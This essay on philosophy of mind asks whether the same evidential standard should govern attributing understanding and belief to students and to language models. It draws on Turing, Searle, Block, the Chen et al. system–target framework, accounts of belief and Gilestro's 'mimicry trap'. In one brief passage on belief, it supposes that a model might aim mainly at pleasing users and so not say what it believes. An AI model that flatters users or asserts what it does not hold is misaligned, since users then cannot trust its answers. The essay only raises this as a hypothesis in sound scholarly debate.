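# Applying one evidential standard to attributions of understanding in humans and language models

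## What is in dispute when we say that a person or a model understands

People ordinarily judge whether someone understands a subject, or believes a claim, by what that person says and does. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce much of the same behaviour. They answer questions, explain the answers and correct mistakes. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether this behaviour justifies attributing understanding or belief to a model, as it does for a person. They disagree partly about what understanding is, and partly about the evidential standard, the rule for what evidence, and how much of it, justifies attributing a mental state.

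Suppose a physics examiner asks why astronauts float inside a space station. A student and a language model both answer that gravity at that height is nearly as strong as on the ground, and that the astronauts float because they and the station are falling together. The examiner then asks what would happen if the station suddenly lost all its sideways speed. Both reply that it would drop towards the Earth, with the astronauts still floating inside until the air began to slow it. The examiner gives both full marks, but writes in the report that the student understands free fall and that the model produced the right words.

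The examiner may have good reasons for treating the student and the model differently. The student has a brain like the examiner's, has felt things fall, and learned physics from a few years of lessons rather than from a large share of the internet. But the exam tested none of that, and the examiner did not ask about it before crediting the student. Anyone who accepts the answers as enough evidence of understanding in the student but not in the model has to explain why.

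### How a language model works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) quotes a description of the result as a "reasonable continuation" of the text so far.

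The ability comes from training. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the network over a vast collection of web pages, books and other text, and at each point compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that token. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or physics. The model learns whatever it does of either because that helps it predict the next token.

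Pre-training produces a model that continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into a model that answers questions by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. Much of a chatbot's manner, including how it talks about itself, comes from this stage.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its activations vary. These are the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, from the text it has received. Researchers can record activations and change them partway through a computation, so they can do experiments on a model that nobody could do on the student. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the weights to long-term knowledge and the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, to working memory.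 It also distinguishes the bare model from an agent, which is a model plus surrounding code that lets it use tools, keep notes and act on the results.

These systems can do much more than answer a question about free fall. By 2022 they could pass entrance exams for graduate school and law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Claus Beisbart gives two later examples. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Beisbart adds that there are still disputes about the discovery. Much of the best-known writing on whether models understand concerns far weaker systems,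 and a failure from 2022 is poor evidence about a model of late 2026.

### The problem of other minds

The examiner cannot observe the student's mind either. Each of us knows some of our own mental states directly, but never anyone else's. The problem of other minds is the question of what, then, justifies our belief that other people have minds at all.

John Stuart Mill gave the traditional answer, an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes his two grounds: other people "have bodies like me", and they show the outward signs that I know feelings cause in my own case. The obvious objection is that this generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares it to noticing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car out of two hundred on the freeway and concluding that all the others have one too.

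Defenders of the analogy reply that one case is enough if it reveals a causal link, but they disagree about which link. An earlier *Other Minds* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two options. Mill's link runs from mental states to behaviour, and applying it to other people requires assuming that like effects have like causes, which is often false. The philosopher Alec Hyslop prefers a link from brain states to mental states, because it requires only the safer assumption that like causes have like effects. In the exam, an analogy based on behaviour extends to the model's answers, while one based on brains applies to the student but gives no reason to think that the model does or does not understand.

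Philosophers who work on the problem of other minds now more often favour inference to the best explanation. We accept that other people have minds, as we accept that electrons exist, because the hypothesis explains what we observe better than its rivals do. In the human case the rivals are weak, such as the hypothesis that God controls everyone else's behaviour. The approach doesn't require others to resemble us closely, so it can also cover animals that behave quite differently. For a language model there is a serious rival hypothesis, that the model only reproduces patterns in its training text, which was written by people who understood physics. It is not obvious that this competes with understanding, since it might describe how the model came to understand, just as a student learns from books by people who understood.

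A third school, inspired by Wittgenstein, denies that attributing mental states involves inference. It holds that behaviour is a criterion of mental states, and that this is part of what mental words mean. No answer has majority support, but people still attribute minds to each other.

The *Other Minds* entry distinguishes a "thick" doubt about whether other people have minds at all from a "thin" doubt about what somebody is thinking on a given occasion. This distinction helps to explain the examiner's unease. The examiner takes it for granted that the student has a mind, so only the thin question is open. With the model, both questions are open, and the examiner has to use the same few answers to address both. The examiner therefore has good reason to want more evidence about the model, but not to treat its answers as worthless.

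### Turing's polite convention

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. One objection he considered came from Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it.

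Turing answered that this demand, taken strictly, would also prevent us from attributing thought to other people, because the only way to be sure that a man thinks would be to be that man. He wrote that instead of arguing over this endlessly, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks."

Turing applied the "polite convention that everyone thinks" to people. For machines, he asked Jefferson to accept a test that examiners already use. An oral exam, or *viva voce*, is the imitation game without the second player. It is used to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined a machine defending its own sonnet. Asked why the poem has a summer's day and not a spring day, the machine replies that a spring day wouldn't scan. It agrees that a winter's day would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner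 objects that Christmas is a winter's day, it replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine an "easy contrivance" if it could keep this up. Turing took that phrase to mean something like a recording of a sonnet with a switch to turn it on.

Current language models can keep it up. The next two thought experiments are meant to show that they could do so and still understand nothing.

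### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle discusses a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the story left unstated, such as whether a man ate his hamburger if it arrived burnt and he stormed out without paying. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which, going by their shapes alone. He knows no Chinese. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

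Searle meant his Chinese room argument to cover any program, including a language model, for which nobody wrote a rule book, and a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse.

The most common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle's opponents can say that the memorised system understands even though the man does not, but Searle accuses them of insisting on their conclusion without argument. The charge has some force, but his own argument also relies heavily on how implausible he finds the alternative.

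Another reply, which bears directly on the exam, is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so if a computer passes the same tests, we must in principle credit it with understanding too. Searle answers in one short paragraph that the issue is not how he knows that other people have cognitive states but "what it is that I am attributing to them". He says the room has already shown that this cannot be just computation and its output.

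Searle is right that what understanding is and how we detect it are separate questions, but the objection was about detection, and this reply doesn't tell the examiner how to detect understanding. Elsewhere in the paper Searle does say how he would go about it. If a robot behaved just as people do over a wide range of situations, he grants, we would attribute mental states to it "pending some reason not to". Learning that a formal program produced the behaviour would be such a reason. So for Searle, behaviour justifies a provisional attribution, which knowledge of the mechanism can overturn.

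That rule is hard to apply evenly. A complete account of the student's neurons would presumably explain the student's answers without mentioning understanding, yet nobody thinks it would show that the student doesn't understand. Rapaport compares calling human cognition "nothing but" neurons firing with calling a model's "nothing but" statistical prediction. Searle defends treating the two differently by arguing that brains have the causal powers to produce intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about things, and that programs by themselves do not. He allows that materials other than neurons might have these powers, but offers no test for them. The case for treating brains and programs differently therefore depends on whether his Chinese room argument succeeds.

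### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that leaves much less room for doubt. In his thought experiment, programmers list every conversation people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

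Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour doesn't count, and he doesn't require the processing to resemble ours. Martians who behaved as we do but worked on quite different principles could be fully intelligent, and to deny it would be "crude human chauvinism".

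The machine could not exist in practice. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he needs only logical possibility, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is, and for that purpose the reply works. But an examiner only has to distinguish between explanations that might be true. Since nobody could build the table, a long and sensible conversation remains good evidence of something more than a table. The same reasoning applies to language models, because their few trillion weights could not store a reply for every conversation they might have.

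Some real programs, though, have done more than a lookup table does and still fallen short of understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, turned key words in the user's sentences into stock questions, and Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a more recent case. An early language model called BERT came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict which option was right. When they altered the test to remove this clue, BERT did little better than guessing.

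High scores had misled people about BERT, but further questions exposed the problem without anyone having to look inside the network. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the fault in his machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes, and the BERT case gives this view some support. More questions help expose the imperfect machines that people actually build, though they would not help against the perfect machine that Block describes.

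### Who holds what

Mitchell and Krakauer's paper is the standard survey of the debate as it stood in 2022 and early 2023. Some of the researchers they covered were impressed by how models performed, and one wrote that Google's LaMDA and similar systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". Others held that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, because the model has no experience of the world that the words describe. A third group rejected the question because they thought a language model was more like a library than a reader, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a library understands its books.

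In a 2022 poll described in the survey, language-processing researchers answered whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Because the question was about what is possible in principle, those who disagreed were ruling out every text-only model that could ever be built, while those who agreed did not necessarily think that the models of 2022 understood language.

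Mitchell and Krakauer suspected that "understanding" might cover several different things, and asked whether statistical correlations on a large enough scale could amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. Mitchell has kept to a similar view. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she considers AI a form of "alien intelligence" and thinks researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

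Four years of better models have not produced agreement. Rapaport counts the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever among those who see signs of intelligence or thinking in language models, while others still side with Searle. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* holds that the models have refuted Searle outright. van Duijn and colleagues call the field "deeply divided" and take a position in between. They reject both "stochastic parrot", a sceptics' name for a system that strings words together by probability without regard to meaning, and "full understander". They argue that training on text gives models conceptual structure that matches parts of the world, but that the models' use of this structure still depends too much on how probable a wording is.

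The argument over whether machines have beliefs is older than language models. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought that this consequence refuted any theory that had it. A language model is a far better candidate for belief than a thermostat, since it can state a claim, defend it and withdraw it. But those who deny that it understands its words usually also deny that it believes them.

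Rapaport holds that what a model's intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take the model to be intelligent. This has some merit as a description of how people use chatbots. But it isn't enough for an examiner, because passing a student also means predicting how the student will handle problems that weren't on the exam. The same prediction about a model will turn out true or false whatever we call the ability behind it.

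## Stating the claim: who understands what, and in which sense

A physics examiner wrote that a student understands free fall. Before asking whether a language model understands it too, we have to decide what the claim covers: whether "the model" includes the web search it can run, whether "free fall" includes a feather drifting down through the air, and whether understanding means answering well or depends on what happens inside the student or model. People who decide these points differently can agree on every exam mark and still disagree about who understands free fall.

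In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish such claims by treating understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. Every claim then has the form "S understands T", and whoever makes it has to specify S, T and the relation. They don't defend a single account of the relation. There may be several kinds of understanding, and a system could have one kind without another.

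### Which system, and which target

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people make claims about a system, and each has a human counterpart.

| Level | What S is | A question about machines | A question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A type of system, before anyone has built and trained a particular one | Do language models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
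| Trained | One particular system after training, with its weights fixed | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do graduates of a particular language institute understand English? |
| Embedded | A trained system plus resources it can use as it works | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it through the steps? | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? |
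| Distributed | Several systems or resources, taken as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person prompting it, as a unit, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

A claim at the base level, such as "Language models don't understand language", is much stronger than it sounds because it covers every system of that type, including ones that nobody has built yet. An exam tests a trained or embedded system, so one model's failures can't establish the claim, just as one failed exam doesn't show that human beings don't understand physics.

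A model with a person prompting it appears in the table twice, as an embedded system, where the model gets the credit, and as part of a distributed one, where the model and the person share it. We usually credit a student who works out a proof with pencil and paper, but we wouldn't credit one who phones a friend for each step, though the two of them together might understand the proof. The reply to Searle that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man in it doesn't, is a claim at the distributed level. Some commercial chatbots pass different questions to different underlying models, which also blurs the levels. If the company doesn't disclose this, an outsider can only make claims about the product as a whole.

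A claim of understanding should specify its target just as carefully. Understanding "language" might mean knowing what words mean or having a command of English syntax, and a system could have one without the other. The relation of understanding may also change with the target, since understanding a programming language may be quite different from understanding a person.

### Two programs that predict a fall

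To compare accounts of understanding, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the distance from a table of observed falls. EQUATION calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can do worse because its formula leaves out air resistance.

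On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. If the relevant ability is answering the questions on this test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because it scores seven points higher. Dr Benchmark, one of the paper's imaginary scientists, accepts this result, but an ability-based account doesn't require it. Researchers who test AI systems on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, usually want to measure a wider ability, so they add questions unlike any the system has met. Asked how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres. LOOK-UP can't answer if its table has entries only for whole seconds. With *g* set to 1.6, EQUATION also gives distances for the Moon, while LOOK-UP would need a new table. The philosopher James Woodward suggests that grasping how something works means being able to answer "what if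 things had been different?" questions. On that version of the account, EQUATION understands more.

Anyone who holds an ability-based account of understanding has to say which ability they mean and how far the results generalize. EQUATION's success in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

Dr Decode, the paper's other scientist, holds a model-based account, on which understanding means having the right internal representations or algorithms. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, including that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP has only pairs of numbers, from which somebody else might work out the relation. On this account, EQUATION therefore understands more, even on the questions where both programs give the same answer, and despite LOOK-UP's seven-point lead.

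It is hard to say which internal properties matter for understanding, and whether having them is enough. If neuroscientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who constantly misapplies it, most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Some philosophers respond with hybrid accounts, which require both an internal representation and the ability to use it.

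EQUATION's formula is also strictly false for anything that falls through air, because it ignores air resistance. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate. Some point out that scientists understand a great deal through idealisations such as the frictionless plane, and others reply that only the accurate part of an idealisation contributes to understanding. Most physics students learn the same formula and get full marks for it, so a judge who counts the missing air resistance against EQUATION should count it against them too.

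### Adding a causal history or an experience

Either account can add further requirements, such as a causal history in which the system got its abilities or representations from the target in the right way. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to particular objects falling through real air. Chen and colleagues think this might justify saying that it understands something narrow, but it would be too generous to say that it understands gravity. They don't say where EQUATION got its formula, so anyone applying this requirement has to find out. The formula's success is good evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point.

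A requirement about causal history can change whether we attribute understanding, even when nothing else differs. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same internal state, but it has never met her. Its representations fit both patients equally well, and so does any advice it might give. Anyone who says that it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on causal history.

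The other possible requirement is subjective experience. It doesn't distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, since presumably neither feels anything, and a judge who required it would have to say that neither understands falling objects. The requirement is more plausible for some targets, such as love. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here the experience may only be a cause of understanding. Perhaps nobody can form an adequate representation of love without having felt it, but the understanding consists in the representation. If so, lacking the experience would be strong evidence that someone doesn't understand love, but the lack of understanding would consist in lacking an adequate representation.

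### Evidence for understanding and what constitutes it

A fever is evidence of flu, but to have flu is to be infected with the virus. The same distinction applies to understanding, except that people disagree about which facts are evidence of understanding and which facts constitute it.

On an ability-based account, good answers are a sample of the understanding itself, while on a model-based account they are only indirect evidence of what is inside. Researchers who examine a language model's activations may be looking at understanding directly if the model-based account is right. On an ability-based account, their findings help predict how the language model will answer new questions. Someone who objects "that's only behaviour" has therefore already assumed that understanding is more than ability, which may be a good assumption but needs its own defence.

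Even on an ability-based account, people usually infer more from a score than it directly shows. When law graduates do well in the bar exam, examiners infer that they can also handle cases unlike those in the exam. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could score in the top 10% without having that wider ability, and certainly without any experience of legal practice. Testing the model on unfamiliar cases would address the first worry. But if legal understanding requires experience of practice, then experience is a constitutive requirement, something a system must have in order to understand, and a graduate who has never met a client doesn't understand the law either.

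Understanding also comes in degrees, and accounts differ on what makes it deeper. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means succeeding in a wider range of situations, while on a model-based account it might mean representing more basic principles. For example, a model that contains Newton's laws is deeper than one with only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's.

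### What it takes to believe something

Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and on the standard view, knowing something involves believing it. If both views are right, a model that has no beliefs understands nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest that an account of machine understanding could avoid this conclusion by allowing representations that aren't beliefs. But whether models have beliefs matters in its own right, and the meaning of that claim is as unclear as the meaning of the claim that they understand.

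*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews the main accounts of belief. On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, you believe that *p* if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if *p* and your other beliefs were true. Inferring a belief from behaviour therefore requires an assumption about desires. The student who writes that gravity is nearly as strong at the space station presumably wants marks and believes that this is the correct answer. The model's identical sentence shows the same belief if the model wants to answer correctly, but if it wants to please whoever is asking, the sentence may only show what it expects them to like.

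Some dispositional accounts count only dispositions to behave and to reason, which pose no special obstacle for machines. Eric Schwitzgebel's account also counts dispositions to have certain experiences, so it treats a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but has no experiences as a borderline case.

Interpretationism, a closely related view whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that make its behaviour interpretable as rational. This seems to imply that McCarthy's thermostat has beliefs. Dennett replies that a system counts as a believer only if attributing beliefs explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device would. A wiring diagram explains a thermostat's behaviour at least as well. For a language model, a complete list of its weights is almost useless in practice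 for predicting what it will say next, while the attribution "it thinks the user is a beginner" may help a good deal.

On a representational account, a belief that *p* is an internal state with the content *p* that plays the right part in causing behaviour. Jerry Fodor's version requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit the generalisations of commonsense psychology. For example, someone who wants a drink and thinks there is one in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge.

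Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply all these accounts to a simulated town called Smallville, whose residents are agents built around a language model. Each agent has a text file that records what it has observed and what it wants. One agent, whose file recorded that it wanted to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions. Those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. The file also contains sentences that can be true or false and that affect what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs on nearly every account except those that require experience or define belief by the details of human cognition.

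This is a strong case, but it concerns an embedded system, and the beliefs are in a file outside the model. A sceptic can also object that we can judge the sentences true or false because we read English, and the dispute is about whether the system does too.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about models without such files. They consider instability the most serious threat, because if a slight rewording of a question can change a model's answer, it is hard to find any one set of beliefs that predicts its behaviour. They consider two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have one stable aim, such as pleasing users, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. They think the question will be easier to settle on a representational account, because researchers have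 complete access to a model's internal states, but they found the evidence inconclusive.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids part of the dispute by saying that models have "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a blog post, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. That is true, but testing can begin before they decide. The term should be applied to humans and models alike, because an exam alone establishes only that a student has quasi-beliefs.

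### Who holds the belief

When we attribute a belief to a language model, we have to ask which part of it holds the belief, a question nobody asks about a student's belief about gravity. Suppose one user credibly tells the model about an event that happened after its training ended, and another user credibly gives an incompatible account. The model then asserts *p* in one conversation and not-*p* in the other.

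Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the obvious candidate, the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. A model in this sense is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because several data centres may handle successive parts of one conversation and a single chip can work on many conversations at once.

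The remaining option is the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin's "virtual instance" is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single computer holds it. On this view, the example involves two believers, so it contains no contradiction.

If the company switches to a different model halfway through a conversation, Chalmers thinks the same believer carries on, because he identifies it with the thread of the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model receives only the text so far and has to build its own internal states from it. They describe an experiment in which Claude, writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the line. A replacement model brought in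 after the first two words might form a representation of "habit" instead. They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, argues that no single believer persists through even an ordinary conversation. He compares it to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, who has full notes from the last one but is still a different person. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *What's it like to be a chat?* that copies of one model are more like doctors with identical memories and dispositions. They also argue that the user and the model create the believer together, as two Dungeons & Dragons players create a character. If they are right, S is a distributed system that includes the user, and an examiner who questions a model helps create the believer being examined.

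The remaining candidate is a persona, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable and recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character, such as the helpful assistant that developers train. They consider two versions. In one, a believer is a persona within a single conversation, so a drastic change of character partway through introduces a new believer. In the other, the same persona is a single believer in every conversation where it appears. In the example, it would then believe both *p* and not-*p*. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is limited because people can usually remember having changed their minds, while the persona in one conversation has no access to the other conversation.

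*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether a belief belongs to the model or to the conversation may depend on the belief. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, to tell whether Google's Gemma 3 represented an answer as factual. They then ran the model through a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The same happened when a different model had written the AI's side, but the effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story. If the probe detects something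 like belief, which is disputed, we could reasonably attribute the belief about sound to the model and the belief about consciousness to the conversation.

### What to write down before testing

Chen and colleagues recommend naming the system, the target and the kind of understanding, then checking that the evidence fits the claim before giving a verdict. If the evidence is too narrow for the claim, the judge can narrow the claim. To attribute belief, the judge also has to choose an account of what belief is and say who the believer is. Writing these choices down in advance makes it harder to change the claim later just because the result is unwelcome.

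The main choice in specifying the system is whether to allow tools. It makes sense to test the model without tools when comparing it with a student in a closed-book exam, and with tools when making a decision about how people will use it. A narrow claim about the target is easier to support than a broad one, but less useful.

The choice of account depends partly on what the verdict is for. Chen and colleagues suggest an ability-based account when the system is a tool, and a model-based one when researchers are studying the system itself. When the system is a companion or a therapist, causal history and experience may matter more. An ability-based account suits comparisons with people because examiners already apply something like it to students, without inspecting their brains. A model-based account handles cases like Block's lookup machine better, and can give grounds for predicting what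 a system will do beyond the test. A judge who thinks that a causal history or an experience is part of what understanding is has to include it among the requirements from the start.

The accounts of belief involve a similar trade-off. Interpretationism and the simpler dispositional accounts let a judge use the same kind of evidence for people and models. A representational account makes use of researchers' extensive access to a model's internals, but it is much harder to apply to a student. The safest choice of believer is a single conversation, because that is what the judge has observed. A claim about what the assistant will tell other users is about the persona or the model, and the judge needs to test it in many separate conversations.

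For the exam on free fall, the examiner might write: "S stands for both this version of the model, without web search, and the student, without a textbook. T is how objects move under gravity, with air resistance only in outline. Understanding T means being able to answer new questions about it, including what would happen if conditions were different. I will treat the answers as a sample of that ability, and any beliefs I attribute to S will apply only within this conversation."

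## What using the same standard requires

After writing down the claim, and before marking, the examiner has to set the evidential standard, which is how good a candidate's answers must be to justify that claim. Almost everyone agrees that the student and the model should face the same standard. They disagree about what that means, because identical answers can be strong evidence about one candidate and weak evidence about the other.

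### Harnad's pen-pal

According to a parity argument, evidence that is enough to attribute understanding or belief to a person is also enough to attribute it to a model. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave an argument of this kind in 1992, when explaining Turing's test. Suppose you have exchanged letters with someone all your life but have never met him. You can infer that your pen-pal has a mind without seeing him. Harnad argued that if a machine could write the same letters, it would be "arbitrary" to deny that it has a mind just because it is a machine.

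The example shows that we can infer a mind without seeing a body, but not that the letters alone justified the inference. In 1992 anybody with a lifelong pen-pal also knew that only people wrote letters like that. Learning that the pen-pal is a machine takes this knowledge away, so it is reasonable to reconsider the letters as evidence, but Harnad rules out dismissing them.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) develop a remark they quote from Harnad into a fuller argument. They argue that if a long conversation convinces us that the other party has a coherent view of the world, along with desires and interests, we have plausible grounds for attributing a mind. We should then keep the attribution unless something defeats it. They concede that meeting a person face to face gives us more evidence, since we can see that the person is built like us and acts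 like us. But they think that having skin or a circulatory system is, at least in principle, irrelevant to having a mind.

Grzankowski and colleagues consider two kinds of defeater. One is a failure to generalise. Suppose a student does well in a tutor's arithmetic tests, and the tutor concludes that the student understands arithmetic. The student then scores no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. Understanding is no longer the best explanation of the earlier marks, and the tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised questions from the tutor's past tests. The other kind of defeater is a fact about causal history, such as how developers trained a model. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that neither kind rules out all attributions of mental states to language models, though either might defeat a particular one.

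Their conclusion is limited to states such as belief, desire and knowledge, for which there are plausible theories with few requirements, and they urge more caution about consciousness. They don't claim that these theories are true of people. A model that meets Fodor's conditions for belief has at least what they call an "F-belief", a minimal kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. The default therefore covers understanding free fall only if understanding also has few requirements, as it does on an ability-based account.

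Grzankowski and colleagues give too much weight to people's readiness to attribute minds, which they treat as defeasible evidence about what mental words mean. People were also ready to attribute a mind to ELIZA, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept that those people were mistaken. The default rule, to attribute understanding unless something defeats the attribution, also doesn't allow for degrees. The examiner knows a good deal about the model before it answers anything, including that it has probably processed thousands of explanations of free fall. The rule gives no way to tell whether this defeats the attribution or only weakens it.

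### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) describes a faulty way of resisting parity. A sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of being lacks an ability. When the being does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, the sceptic redescribes the performance as imitation and keeps the original view. Each step can be legitimate by itself, but the reasoning becomes a trap when no possible performance could change the verdict.

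Gilestro's main historical case is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished neoclassical poetry by her early teens. In 1772 Boston printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe that an African woman could have written the poems. On Gilestro's account, eighteen prominent Bostonians, including the governor, questioned her about the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers, and she printed the statement at the front of her book in 1773. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet", and he named nothing that she could have written to change his mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing forms of reasoning, and that nothing in the debate over language models is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people.

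The committee's mistake was to make Wheatley take an exam that white poets didn't have to take, when it had no good reason to suspect her of copying more than it suspected them. But it accepted the result as settling the question, whereas Jefferson made the different mistake of being unwilling to accept any result. An examiner who gives a language model an extra test repeats the committee's mistake unless there is a good reason for the test.

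Gilestro offers seven questions for detecting the trap.

| Test | Question for the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Is the thing you say is missing something that nobody could observe? |
| Ontological precedence | Does your verdict follow from what the system is, whatever it does? |
| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? |
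| Goalposts | Did you change the criterion after a system met it? |
| Mechanism | Are you objecting to how the system did it, and not to what it did? |
| Contamination | Do you count training against a machine but not education against a person? |

The first three tests are structural, and Gilestro thinks that failing any one of them shows that someone is in the trap. The other four are symptoms, each of which can have an innocent explanation. For example, someone who revises one benchmark may have learned that it was a bad one.

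He cites Loru and colleagues (2025) as an example of inconsistency. They compared how well six language models and non-expert people judged the credibility of news sources. In his summary, the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, and the people did no better than chance. Yet Loru and colleagues described the models' success as an "illusion of knowledge", and described the people as using different and less consistent indicators. One can defend the first description, since a model might recognise a source's reputation without checking anything. But the same standard requires asking how the people reached their judgments too.

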